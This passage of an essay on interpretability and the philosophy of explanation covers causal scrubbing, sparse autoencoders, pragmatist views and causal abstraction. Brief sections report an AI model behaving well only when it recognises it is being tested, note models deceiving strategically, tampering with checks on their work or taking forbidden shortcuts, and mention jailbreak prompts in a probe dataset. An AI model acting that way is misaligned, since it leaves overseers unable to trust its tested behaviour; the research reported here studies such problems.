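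3. Only the first number should matter to A, so the program keeps the 4 and fills the other two places from another random input. It does the same for B, keeping only the second number, 3.

The components might end up running on these inputs:

| Component | What the program preserves | Input the component receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | the first number, 4 | (4, 9, 6) |
| B | the second number, 3 | (7, 3, 1) |
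| C | nothing | (1, 7, 2) |

D then combines activations from three unrelated inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, A signals "yes", B signals "no", and D outputs "yes", which is still the correct output for (5, 6, 7). The program repeats this with many reference inputs and compares the average performance with that of the unmodified network.

Suppose the hypothesis is wrong because A checks both numbers by itself and B does nothing. The network still gets every answer right, so Sullivan's map rule would not reveal the error. But for the reference input (1, 2, 9), the correct answer is "no", and the program might run A on a first number of 2 and a second number of 9, since the second number is supposed to be irrelevant to A. A would then signal "yes" and the network would answer wrongly. Over many draws, such errors would lower the score.

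### What the percentages measure

Redwood scores a hypothesis by how much of the network's performance survives. It measures performance by the loss, a number that is higher when the predictions are worse. With L₀ as the loss of a baseline that stands for having explained nothing,

performance recovered = (L₀ − L of the scrubbed network) / (L₀ − L of the original network) × 100%

A score of 100% means the scrubbed network does as well as the original, and 0% means it does no better than the baseline. The score can also go above 100% or below zero. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, calls the score an "arithmetic aid" and warns that it means little as a fraction.

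Redwood applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The string "(())" is balanced, whereas "())(" is not, although it has equal numbers of each kind and starts with an opening one. The researchers made three claims about the network:

1. Two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind. A third head checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens.
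2. The first two heads take their information from a single position, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses.
3. The third head uses every position in the string, and what matters at each is whether the parentheses from there to the end contain an imbalance of the forbidden kind.

Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88% of performance, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. Some drop was to be expected, because a more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, and the combined hypothesis mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. But a fully correct hypothesis would have lost almost nothing. Redwood Research concluded that its account was subtly wrong in several ways.

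The 72% score is measured against a baseline loss of 4.30, obtained by shuffling the right answers among the strings. The original network's loss was 0.0003, so a score of 72% corresponds to a loss of about 1.2. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57, which is better than the scrubbed network's. This comparison makes the scrubbed network look worse than it is, because the measure penalises confident mistakes heavily and the network remained very confident. But it does show that the score doesn't mean 72% of what the network does has been explained.

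The other experiment used a different baseline. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studies a two-layer language model with attention heads and no MLPs. The original loss was 0.160 on text chosen so that induction would often help. Feeding the induction heads a different, random text raised it to 0.213. A hypothesis's score is the percentage of this 0.053 gap that it recovers, so the 86% here is not comparable with the 88% on the parenthesis checker.

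An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at each position it can attend to, and copies a value from wherever they match. In the simple textbook hypothesis about induction, the query is the current token, the key at each position is the token before it, and the value is the token at that position. After the second "Durs", the head would attend to the "ley" that followed the earlier "Durs" and copy it.

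When tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of the gap, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. Together they recovered 35%. The researchers then revised the hypothesis to let the heads match up to three consecutive tokens instead of one and to allow more information from the first layer. They also treated three first-layer heads, which usually attend to copies of the current token, as if they attended only to the current token itself. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%.

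An intermediate version had scored higher, at 91%, but the researchers moved on from it because it left several first-layer heads untouched and so made weaker claims about what they do. A hypothesis that treats everything as relevant would score 100% and explain nothing. Researchers can therefore use the score to measure how much performance a simplification loses, but they have to decide whether the simplification is worth that loss.

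### What a pass leaves open

A high score is evidence that, on inputs like those in the dataset, the network does not need the information that the program scrambled. It is weaker evidence that the researcher has described the remaining information correctly. The program uses a feature only to check which inputs agree on it, so it can't distinguish between two features that are perfectly correlated in the dataset.

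Suppose that in the worked example the first number is always 1, 3, 4, 6 or 8, so the numbers greater than 3 are exactly the even ones. The hypotheses "A checks whether the first number is greater than 3" and "A checks whether the first number is even" would then allow the same replacements and get the same scores. Adding a 2 or a 5 to the dataset would make it possible to distinguish them.

Features that are merely well correlated are also hard to tell apart. In an early test on the parenthesis checker, the researchers assumed that two heads only compared the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, which recovered 88%. The score rose to 93% when they added the check on the first parenthesis, but they could not have told from the 88% alone that a check was missing.

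Someone who needs predictions on similar inputs could use either description of A, but on Strevens's view at most one of them can be right, because they differ on which change to the first number would have changed the answer.

The method has other blind spots:

- It can only use replacements that exist in the dataset. If a hypothesis concerns a particular name at three particular positions, there may be no second text that matches.
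- It requires exact agreement on a feature. For a continuous quantity such as a proportion, it cannot test whether nearly equal values are interchangeable.
- Drawing two activations independently can remove interference between them, which can make a false hypothesis look better than it is.
- A hypothesis can score well while omitting components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers.

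To address the last two problems, Redwood proposes letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way lowers its score most. The choice of graph is another difficulty, because equivalent graphs can have different nodes and so permit different replacements. Researchers often rewrite the network in an equivalent form before a test, for instance by splitting one output into a sum of two. Chan and colleagues count this freedom among the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

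### How researchers use these methods now

Circuit discovery has become a standard technique. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, presents ACDC as the automated alternative to slow manual analysis. Researchers have also applied circuit methods well beyond GPT-2 small. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Different heads sometimes took over a function during training, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A description of the algorithm may therefore remain accurate after a list of heads has gone out of date.

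The indirect-object task has become a test case for newer methods. Partly because researchers already knew so much about the circuit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the task to study why GPT-2 small gets some sentences wrong. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Wang and colleagues' 99.3% counted only how often the model scored the right name above the wrong one, on their own set of sentences, so the two figures probably don't measure the same behaviour.

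The circuit is now so well known that it is less useful for evaluating AI systems that do interpretability research. A system that returns the right heads may be recalling them from its training data instead of finding them in GPT-2. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and lists the "canonical" heads, but credits the work to the wrong organisation.

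Causal scrubbing has had fewer users. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both 2022 projects, wrote in a later review on the original post's page that there had been little follow-up and that the method was "moderately annoying to implement". Most of the applications that other commenters list there involve toy models, such as networks trained on modular arithmetic. Variengien, who co-wrote the indirect-object study, did test that circuit with causal scrubbing, leaving the MLPs intact on every path. Shlegeris called Redwood's results on the task mediocre and came to doubt that he knew what the percentages meant.

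## The view that an explanation is a simplification chosen for a purpose

A researcher can't tell from a causal scrubbing score whether her simplification is good enough. Pragmatists about explanation think she should decide by asking what she wants the explanation for, even if she then leaves out attention heads that make a difference.

### Limited researchers in a complicated world

Angela Potochnik, who doubts Strevens's cohesion requirement, defends this view at length in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). Almost everything scientists study has many interacting causes, and people can think about only a few at once. Potochnik argues that scientists cope by looking for causal patterns, regularities in how an effect changes when a cause does. A single event usually fits several patterns, and a scientist's interests determine which one she describes.

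Biologists, for example, often explain how many eggs a bird lays by working out which number would leave it with the most surviving young. These models treat offspring as if they copied their parents, and ignore how genes combine. Genetics can affect which traits evolve, so this falsehood may concern a real difference-maker. If it does, Strevens would count it against the model. Potochnik would not, because the biologist wants to explain the pattern that links egg number to survival, and a geneticist can study the pattern that involves genes. Potochnik describes idealisation in science as "rampant and unchecked", meaning that scientists idealise constantly and seldom go back to remove the falsehoods.

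A researcher who wants to know how language models copy names could treat GPT-2 small in the same way. She might leave out the two negative name movers, although they lower the logit difference, because they belong to a different pattern, perhaps the hedging that Wang and colleagues suspected.

Catherine Elgin (not the Elgin who wrote with Sober) argues in *True Enough* (2017) that a falsehood can itself help people understand. A tailor's swatch of cloth draws attention to its colour and weave and away from its size. An idealised model similarly displays a feature it shares with the real thing and leaves out whatever hides that feature. Elgin calls such models felicitous falsehoods. Whether one is true enough depends on its use and on whether the whole account it belongs to fits the evidence.

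One of Elgin's examples is Copernicus, who put the planets on circular paths around the Sun. The paths are not circles, yet he understood the planets better than astronomers who had them circling the Earth. A critic could reply that his understanding came from the true part of the theory and that the circles contributed nothing to it. Elgin doubts that we can always separate the two, since falsehoods are central to many models.

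Wang and colleagues' ablated network might be what Elgin calls a felicitous falsehood, since silencing 118 heads makes the name copying easier to see. On her view, it could be one even if some of those heads matter.

### Whether a network has one true decomposition

Researchers have to divide a network into components before they can say which ones matter. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to the assumption that there is one correct way to do this. They find this assumption in the metaphor of "carving neural networks at their joints", which they quote from Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

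Their main example involves sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The directions d and the offset b stay fixed after training, while the amounts a depend on the input. Training penalises the SAE for using many directions at once, so most amounts are zero on any input. Researchers call each entry in the list a latent, and hope that each latent corresponds to one concept.

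The researcher chooses the number of latents, and this choice affects what she finds. A short list might have one latent for names, while a longer one has separate latents for first names and surnames. This is called feature splitting, and researchers have no principled way to say which list is right. Many treat that as a defect, but Williams and colleagues reply that it is one only if there is a single right list to find. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on their question, without asking which is the true level. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may likewise need a different decomposition from someone who wants to detect deception. Philosophers call this position explanatory pluralism.

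The comparison with biology supports only a weak pluralism. Organs consist of cells, so a physiologist and a cell biologist can both be right, and Strevens could accept both accounts. A stronger pluralism needs decompositions that cut across each other, with no way to translate between them. Feature splitting might be an example, or SAEs might be poor at finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Disagreement between SAEs is therefore weak evidence that networks have no single correct set of features.

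Williams and colleagues would judge each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention across different research contexts, so they do not accept just any decomposition. One that misdescribed the network badly enough would presumably fail at all three.

### Virtues besides accuracy

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to their paper on whether networks contain explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a longer list of criteria from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesians judge an explanation by how probable it makes the evidence and how plausible it was before the evidence was considered. Thomas Kuhn looked for accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new discoveries). The physicist David Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, so that changing a detail would spoil it. The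 nomological tradition values explanations that appeal to general laws.

By these criteria, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find compact proofs promising. In a compact proof, a researcher uses her account of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, with less computation than checking every input would take. A wrong account would give a weak bound or none, so the method favours accounts that are both accurate and simple.

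A realist can accept the whole list of virtues by treating simplicity and scope as signs that an explanation is true, while a pragmatist values them because they make an explanation easier to use. Simplicity and scope can conflict with accuracy, and Kuhn observed that two scientists who share a list of virtues may still weigh them differently. Somebody who drops an attention head to simplify a circuit gives up some accuracy for simplicity, and the list doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up.

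### From faithfulness to downstream tasks

Buck Shlegeris came to a pragmatic position through his own tests of faithfulness. When Redwood began its causal scrubbing experiments, the low scores convinced him that the explanations were seriously incomplete. A few months after publishing the method, he was less sure, and wrote that the explanations might be good enough for AI safety work or might be too wrong to be useful. He suggested that researchers keep using the scores to search for explanations, then judge a project by what the explanation enabled them to do, such as construct inputs that fool the model.

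In his later review, he judged that the main contribution of causal scrubbing had been negative results, which led him and his colleagues to give up interpretability research. He thought nobody had produced, or would produce, a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model, so measures of faithfulness no longer seemed very important to him. He recommended that people who work with a model's internals measure their success on downstream tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.

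This argument differs from Potochnik's. Shlegeris gave up on faithful explanations because he thought they were unattainable. If a method could produce them easily, he would no longer have that reason, but Potochnik could still prefer the simpler account.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a similar policy in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The researchers now choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then a proxy task, which is a measurable problem on today's models that indicates progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first. The proxy task can test understanding, for example by having a researcher predict what an intervention will do and then check the prediction.

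Their leading example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in activation space associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. They understood what was happening inside the model only very incompletely.

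In the post, Google DeepMind's researchers state the pragmatic view unusually frankly. They think networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that "also matter for performance". They are willing to ignore the heuristics, or just limit their effect. Fleisher's defence of LIME as an attempt at minimal idealisation would not work for this policy, because the researchers say outright that what they leave out makes a difference.

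### Sparse autoencoders against a simple baseline

The team's disappointment with SAEs contributed to the change. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests, using activations from layer 20 of the open model Gemma 2 9B. The baseline was a linear probe, which classifies a request by a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation vector. The SAE probes could use only 1 to 50 latents.

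The researchers expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental features of the training data. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and used 3,850 from other sources for the main test. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text intended to trick a model into complying, and the test used jailbreaks that were absent from training. Harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capitals, made the task even harder.

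Each probe's score was its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.99 on the unfamiliar set. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents could, and they also did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but they did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

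The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's approximation of each activation vector, which omits part of the vector, instead of on the vector itself. The omitted part looked almost irrelevant on familiar test data, where using the approximation lowered the score by only 0.0018. On the unfamiliar set of requests, it lowered the score by 0.048, about 27 times as much.

SAEs did help the researchers examine their data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and they realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. Correcting the dataset before comparing the probes helped the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAE probes with simple baselines on many datasets and found that simpler methods could also uncover such problems. Its SAE probes did worse than the baselines on average, though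 the paper leaves open whether SAEs help with other tasks.

Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority, as a pragmatist would, but they did not conclude that the latents were false. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case an accurate SAE would have no latent for it, or it may have one that the SAE failed to capture. The linear probe's success shows that the activations contain information about harmful intent, but not that the model uses it, so it does not explain anything about the model. Usefulness on a task can therefore justify choosing a method without justifying belief in an explanation.

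### The case for full understanding

Some researchers still want complete explanations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which a member of OpenAI's interpretability team published in December 2025, compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. The programmer may form a misleading picture this way, whereas with a proper debugger she quickly finds that several of her assumptions were wrong. The post also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones.

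The post cites, as evidence of progress, models that its author and colleagues trained to have few connections. Their circuits for simple behaviours need about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each, not counting the MLPs, which are left in place. The new circuits also pass a slightly harder test, which replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, rather than over sentences like those in the task. But these are new models, built to be easy to interpret, and the test is still weaker than causal scrubbing. The post concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest available measures.

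A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that its goal is coherent. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might overturn the answer, and a large model contains too much detail for that. If the goal is only a more robust answer than usual, the commenter sees little reason to call it ambitious.

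Both sides mostly defend their approach by its usefulness. The ambitious researchers value full understanding because they expect it to help with debugging and with future systems. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objects that curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

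### Useful and misleading

An explanation can be useful to somebody because it misleads. A lender might welcome an explanation that hides the feature behind its refusals, and Slack and colleagues showed how to make LIME and SHAP produce one. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) warn that false but convincing explanations give people unsupported confidence in AI. If usefulness were all that mattered, the pragmatist could not object to what the lender does.

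Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that context determines what counts as relevant to an explanation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied in 1987 that, without some limit on what context can make relevant, an astrologer could explain the date of a president's death by the positions of the planets. The facts about the planets would be true, and astrologers would consider them relevant.

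The pragmatist can answer that the only purposes that count are understanding, prediction and control. Potochnik requires a real causal pattern, and Elgin requires an account that fits the evidence. These conditions exclude the astrologer and the lender. They are harder to apply when an explanation succeeds at the task people have set but fails at the one they care about. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

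The Sonnet experiment could have gone wrong in the same way. If the direction that the researchers subtracted also carried something about misbehaviour, subtracting it might have made the model misbehave, and the 8% would be weak evidence of how the model acts when it believes nobody is testing it. Google DeepMind's researchers don't think this happened, but they list it as something to check. Checking it requires knowing what the direction does in the network, so even a thoroughly practical project depends on getting some causal facts right.

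A tool's success at one job can also lead people to trust it too much at another. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that read a model's activations and had all helped people or AI agents audit specially trained models. An automated investigator edited prompts and measured how often a model's behaviour changed. A second AI agent then judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Agents with the tools did no better than an agent that only read the transcript. Some of the tools' outputs helped, but others missed the relevant information or misled the agent, and the outputs almost never stated what caused what.

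This matters for how developers use such tools. Karvonen and colleagues point out that finding that a model regarded a forbidden shortcut as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have refused it. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive. They tested fairly simple behaviours, so the tools may do better on the complex ones that worry developers most.

### Purposes choose the question

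One way to combine the two views is to have the researcher choose the question to suit her purpose and let facts about the network determine the answer. Causal scrubbing, as Redwood Research defines it, already works like this. The researcher chooses the inputs and the quantity to measure, but the network determines whether scrambling a component changes the result. A commenter on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* defends measuring a single quantity because someone who wants to know why a model performs well doesn't need to explain everything else about its outputs.

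The purpose of an explanation also determines which contrast it should address. In van Fraassen's example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam and not Eve, why the apple and not a pear, or why he ate it and didn't throw it away. Interpretability researchers choose a contrast when they pick a metric. They can use the logit difference to study why GPT-2 scores "Mary" above "John", or the probability of "Mary" to study why it scores that name above every other token.

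The question can also specify how much precision is required, which was awkward for Strevens's account. A researcher who will tolerate some error can ask why the average logit difference is above 3 instead of why it is 3.56. A head that adds 0.1 then makes no difference by itself, so she can leave it out by Strevens's own criterion. She should fix the tolerance before the experiment, because otherwise she could always choose one that her explanation meets.

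Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* reaches a similar position by starting from the practical questions people have about a model, such as whether it is fair or safe to deploy. It argues that the answers should use concepts people understand while remaining provably faithful to the model's low-level details.

A committed pragmatist would accept much of this and still deny that the facts settle the rest. Williams and colleagues could point out that two researchers with the same dataset, metric and tolerance may still divide the network differently, one into heads and the other into directions, and that the right choice may depend on their purposes. Potochnik would also deny that a good answer must include everything that makes a difference to the question. If thousands of small heuristics together keep the logit difference above 3, then on the compromise an explanation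 that omits them is incomplete, however convenient. Potochnik could reply that completeness would not make a list of thousands of heuristics the better explanation, because no human would gain any understanding from it.

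## The view that a coarser description can be causally exact

Even if thousands of heuristics matter to a behaviour, an explanation doesn't have to list them. A physicist can explain why a sealed can burst in a fire by giving the temperature and pressure of the gas inside, without mentioning individual molecules, although every one contributes to the pressure. Those two quantities group together an enormous number of molecular states, so they include the molecules' contribution without misstating it. They are enough to work out what would have happened if someone had cooled the can.

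Causal abstraction applies this idea to neural networks. On this view, a description can be far simpler than the network and still be causally exact, as long as every intervention it covers has the effect it predicts.

### Causes at the right grain

In *Mental Causation* (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagines a bird that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson suggests that another shade of red would have made a difference, but the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. "Because it was red" is a better explanation. Yablo calls such a cause proportional to its effect, since it contains just enough detail to account for the effect. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the bird to illustrate how finely a causal model should divide the values of its variables.

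Proportionality can seem to favour explanations that are too general. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's account of explanation either fails to favour high-level explanations or favours ones that are almost empty. "The bird met something that makes it peck" fits the effect even better than "the target was red", because it also covers food and any other trigger, but it is almost uninformative.

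Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, answers such criticisms by reformulating proportionality and adding a second idea, conditional irrelevance. Let *E* be the effect, *Y* a coarse variable such as whether the target is red, and *X* a finer one such as its exact shade. *X* is irrelevant to *E* given *Y* if changing *X* while holding *Y* fixed never changes *E*. Changing the target from crimson to scarlet leaves it red, and the bird still pecks. Changing it to green would stop the pecking, but only because the target would no longer be red.

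So the exact shade does make a difference, but we may still leave it out once we have said that the target is red. We could leave out the courtier's gravity for a different reason, which is that it made no difference to whether the sultan died. *Autonomy generalised* uses Woodward's idea to explain how other sciences can proceed without most of the details of physics. On its account, this independence can be partial, so some lower-level details may still matter even given the higher-level facts.

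In *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*, Levy and Bechtel make the related argument that a scientist can sometimes explain how a mechanism behaves by ignoring the specifics of its parts and describing only which parts affect which, with tools such as graph theory. For instance, a thermostat and a cell that regulates its own supply of a protein both contain a loop in which a rise in some quantity causes that quantity to fall again. The loop explains why the quantity stays steady in each, and the chemistry of the protein would add little to the explanation. Craver's complaint about "mechanism sketches" has less force here, because the scientist has described the organisation completely and left out only the materials.

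### Two models and a translation between them

To apply these ideas to a network, researchers need to say exactly when a coarse description matches a detailed one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start with a causal model,

M = (V, F)

where *V* is a set of variables, each with its possible values, and *F* contains a mechanism for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of others. To run the model is to work out every variable in order, beginning with those that depend on nothing else. Run(M) is the resulting list of values.

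An intervention changes one or more mechanisms. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces a mechanism with a constant, so the variable no longer depends on anything. Setting a head's output to zero, or to its value on another input, is a hard intervention.

Now let *L* be a low-level model, such as a network, and *H* a high-level one, such as an algorithm that a person can follow. We need one map, τ, that translates states of *L* into states of *H*, and another, ω, that translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

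τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention *i* that ω can translate. The left-hand side intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. The right-hand side translates the intervention first, applies it to the algorithm and runs that. If the two always agree, then the algorithm correctly predicts what every translatable intervention on the network will do. Sullivan's map rule only required the same outputs for the same inputs.

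Constructive abstraction is the most intuitive kind of exact transformation. The researcher assigns each high-level variable a group of low-level variables and writes a rule that converts the group's values into a value of the high-level variable. The groups cannot overlap, but some low-level variables may belong to none. These choices determine τ and ω. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every such alignment can be broken down into three steps: ignore some variables, merge others into groups, and merge values that the high-level model treats as the same.

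### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees have learned the task, but pigeons have not.

An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. We can build it from XNOR gates, which output 1 if their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. With inputs A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1,

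B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)

C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

where C = 1 means "yes, the same relation".

The low-level model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of four units each. It uses the function ReLU(n), which returns n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Write d₁ for h₁ + h₂ and d₂ for h₃ + h₄. With inputs of 0 and 1, d₁ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and d₂ does the same for the second pair. The second layer's four units are ReLU(d₁ − d₂), ReLU(d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂. The output is

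y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂)

and y = 0 counts as "yes", while anything above 0 counts as "no". Geiger, Harding and Icard print the two 0.99 weights without minus signs, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues subtract these terms in a larger version of the network, and the minus signs are necessary. Without them, two pairs that both differ would give 1.98 and the network would wrongly answer "no".

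To align the two models, let B₁ correspond to h₁ and h₂, with the value 1 if they are equal. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way, and C corresponds to the output. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

Suppose the input is (1, 1, 1, 0), so the first pair matches and the second differs. The interchange intervention keeps this input but gives h₁ and h₂ the values they take on a second input, (0, 1, 0, 0), where the first pair differs. The corresponding intervention on the circuit sets B₁ to 0.

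| | Ordinary run | With h₁ and h₂ from the second input |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| h₃, h₄ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Second layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | no | yes |
| B₁, B₂ in the circuit | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| C in the circuit | 0 (no) | 1 (yes) |

The network outputs "no" for each of these inputs on its own. When we combine them, it outputs "yes", as the circuit predicts. The circuit and the network agree on every interchange of this kind, because the output depends on the first layer only through d₁ and d₂, and each of these is 0 or 1 for every input.

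The circuit is exact even though it has no variable for the second hidden layer, which the network needs. If we set that layer to zero, *y* is always 0 and the network outputs "yes" for every input, which is wrong for 8 of the 16 possible inputs. An elimination test would therefore keep the layer. The circuit can omit it because the way C depends on B₁ and B₂ already includes what the layer does. Strevens might reach a similar result by making his statements about the layer less specific, but he couldn't just remove them.

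The circuit also leaves out which member of a differing pair is larger. The network encodes this, since h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 0 in one case and 0 and 1 in the other. But both cases give d₁ = 1, so the detail is irrelevant, in Woodward's sense, given B₁.

The circuit matches the network only for activations that some input can produce. No input makes h₁ and h₂ both 1. If we forced both to 1, our rule would set B₁ to 1 because they are equal, and with a matching second pair the circuit would answer "yes". But the network would compute 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and answer "no". We therefore have to specify which interventions a claim of exactness covers, much as we have to specify the inputs and the metric for a claim of irrelevance.

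This network has other exact abstractions besides the circuit. One is a table of the 16 inputs and their answers, which has no intermediate variables, and the full network is trivially an exact description of itself. Franklin-Hall's worry applies again here, because exactness doesn't favour one of these over the others. The table is enough for someone who only wants the answers, but someone who wants to know what would happen if the network got the first pair wrong needs at least the circuit, because the table has no variable for that result.

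### When a variable is spread across neurons

Geiger and his co-authors built that network by hand so that each pair would have its own neurons. Training seldom separates them so cleanly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a simple example in which two hidden neurons store two binary inputs on axes tilted by 20°, so each neuron carries a mixture of both. The input (1, 0) becomes roughly (0.94, −0.34), and (1, 1) becomes (1.28, 0.60). If we copy only the first neuron's value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0), the resulting state corresponds to inputs of about 1.32 and 0.12, which make no sense in the original model.

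The remedy is to rotate the axes back before intervening. We can always undo a rotation, so it loses no information and only redescribes the same network with different variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard call a reversible redescription a translation, and they call *H* an abstraction-under-translation of *L* if *H* is a constructive abstraction of some translation of *L*. They propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system.

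Researchers can find a suitable rotation with distributed alignment search. They choose an algorithm and keep the network's weights fixed. For a pair of inputs, they work out what the algorithm would output on the first input if one of its variables had the value it takes on the second. Then they run both inputs through the network, rotate the two activation vectors at some layer, copy a few coordinates from the second vector into the first, undo the rotation and run the remaining layers. If the network's output differs from the algorithm's, they adjust the rotation and repeat the process with other pairs.

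In a network trained to compare pairs, earlier work by Geiger and others had found no group of neurons that matched an intermediate variable of the circuit. Rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal a match. This is striking because the researchers had trained the network only on the task, not on comparing each pair separately.

The definition permits much stranger translations. In one possible circuit, one gate compares the first pair and another computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. No gate compares only the second pair, but we can still define a variable that is 1 when the first gate and the final answer agree and 0 otherwise. This variable always has the value that B₂ would have. To set B₁ to 1, we would have to fix the first gate at 1 and rewire the second gate so that its output depended only on the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this circuit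 implements the XNOR algorithm in a minimal sense, because whoever makes these edits has complete control over it, but they deny that every such implementation explains much.

If translations are unrestricted, almost any algorithm can be proved to fit almost any network that performs the task. Researchers therefore usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but these may be too restrictive. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. No linear map separates identity from position. But Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no example in a large pretrained language model where a causal variable requires a non-linear map.

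### How close a match has to be

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers usually measure how close the match is with interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The hand-built network scores 100%. If every activation comes from the original input, the interventions change nothing, and the measure reduces to how often the network and the algorithm give the same output for the same input. This is the probabilistic form of Sullivan's map rule.

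Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case of approximate abstraction. In the definition by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the researcher chooses how to compare a translated state of the network with the algorithm's state, what probability to assign each intervention, and how to combine the comparisons into one number.

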